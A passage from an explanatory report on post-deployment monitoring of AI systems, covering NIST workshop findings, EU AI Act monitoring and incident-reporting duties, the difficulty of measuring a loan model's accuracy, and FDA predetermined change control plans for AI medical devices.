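Missing ground truth is a barrier in the first category. Participants also had trouble setting a baseline for normal performance and deciding how large a drop should trigger a review. A more ordinary problem in the second category is that the parts of a distributed system keep separate logs, so an engineer who wants to follow one request has to assemble its history from several places.

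A third barrier is that developers and deployers don't share enough information. A developer may not know how customers use its model unless the customers monitor and report that use. Customers may not know what data the developer trained the model on or what it has recently changed. Companies willing to share logs may be unable to do so because the logs contain personal data or because of privacy promises to their business customers. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, know even less about how people use them and can't withdraw a faulty version.

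Participants also complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring methods and were unsure what to do after detecting an anomaly. Rao and colleagues record these views but don't measure how common each problem is or recommend particular methods. *New Report*, NIST's announcement accompanying the document in March 2026, invites comments on how the agency could best help.

### Who has to monitor what

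One question the workshops left open was who should do the monitoring. Neither the developer nor the deployer can do all of it. A hospital can compare sepsis alerts with its patients' diagnoses, which the vendor can't do without the hospital's data. But Anthropic's customers couldn't have seen that the company was sending short requests to the wrong servers.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides the work by law. It calls the developer the provider and gives both sides duties for high-risk systems, which include many that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. Four articles cover most of the monitoring:

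| Article | Who is responsible | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring its operation |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report risks and serious incidents |
| 72 | Provider | Follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime |
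| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. A deployer also takes on the provider's duties if, for example, it substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells one under its own name.

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must normally report it within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but within 10 days for a death and within 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

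The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

### Where the duties go beyond the evidence

Article 72 requires the provider to evaluate whether the system continues to comply with the Act, which includes having an appropriate level of accuracy. For some systems, nobody knows how to measure that from ordinary records. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen 1,000 loan applicants. It rejects 200 and lends to the other 800, of whom 40 fail to repay. The bank never learns what the rejected applicants would have done:

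| Rejected applicants who would have defaulted | Share of all defaulters the model caught | Sound borrowers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 140 |
| 10 of 200 | 10 of 50 (20%) | 190 |

In the second row, 5% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, the same rate as among approved applicants. The model is then no better than choosing applicants at random, but the bank's records are identical in both rows.

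The bank could find out by lending to a random sample of the applicants the model rejects. Like withholding sepsis alerts, this would mean knowingly taking a risk in order to measure it. A team at a bank was among those that told Leest and colleagues they couldn't run such experiments. A provider can use a proxy signal such as input drift instead, but would still need real outcomes to check it against.

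Article 26 has a different weakness because a deployer that follows the provider's instructions depends on the provider to know what to check and which limits to use. A threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another, as the sepsis alerts showed.

Article 73 works best for faults that people notice. The reporting period begins when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a failure that nobody detects goes unreported. The provider must also judge whether the system caused the harm or probably did, which requires the kind of diagnosis that engineers find hardest. The Act allows for this by letting the provider file an incomplete report and finish it later. Tesla's late crash reports show that a company also needs to check that its data collection is working.

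The logging duty in Article 12 is much easier to meet, since software has long recorded events automatically. Choosing which events to record and keeping the records long enough is harder. Article 26 requires keeping logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An employer may have to wait a year or more to learn whether a hiring model's predictions were good, and it will need to have kept the original predictions until then.

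### Why regulators act anyway

The AI Act's preamble gives practical reasons for these duties. Monitoring after release lets providers learn from experience and correct problems in time, particularly in systems that keep learning while in use. Deployers know the setting and the people affected, so they may notice risks that the provider did not foresee. Rao and colleagues also argue for monitoring in general, because tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that can't reproduce the variety of real use.

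These are good reasons not to wait for perfect monitoring methods. A company that can't measure accuracy continuously can already keep logs, name the people responsible and report known incidents. Incident reports could also supply some of the evidence from live systems that Naveed and colleagues found missing.

Companies may monitor whatever is easiest to document. For example, a provider might write a plan around a drift dashboard without checking whether its alarms coincide with wrong answers. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this concern when they mentioned Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people are judged by it. An authority reviewing such a plan should therefore ask for evidence that the monitor detects real errors, or for a statement that none exists yet.

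### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to get a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

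The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, first finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the planned modifications. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce those risks.

Suppose a company sells software that finds polyps in images of the bowel and plans to retrain it for a new camera. Its protocol could require the new version to find at least 90% of the polyps in a separate test set of labelled images. If the new version finds only 88%, the company can't release it under the plan. The test set also has to be large enough to measure this rate precisely. With 300 polyps, a measured rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so the true rate could be below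 87%.

The FDA accepts such plans because manufacturers can improve these devices repeatedly as they collect new data, and a full review each time would delay useful updates. Its approach also requires less that nobody knows how to do, because the main test takes place before the update, on images that experts have already labeled.

A plan controls the changes that the manufacturer makes, but not changes in the hospitals that use the device. The guidance also recommends monitoring in real use where appropriate, but the manufacturer then has to work with the same missing and distorted labels as any hospital. Plans are optional, and a manufacturer that never changes its model doesn't need one, even if the model becomes less accurate as patients and equipment change. It must still report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused.
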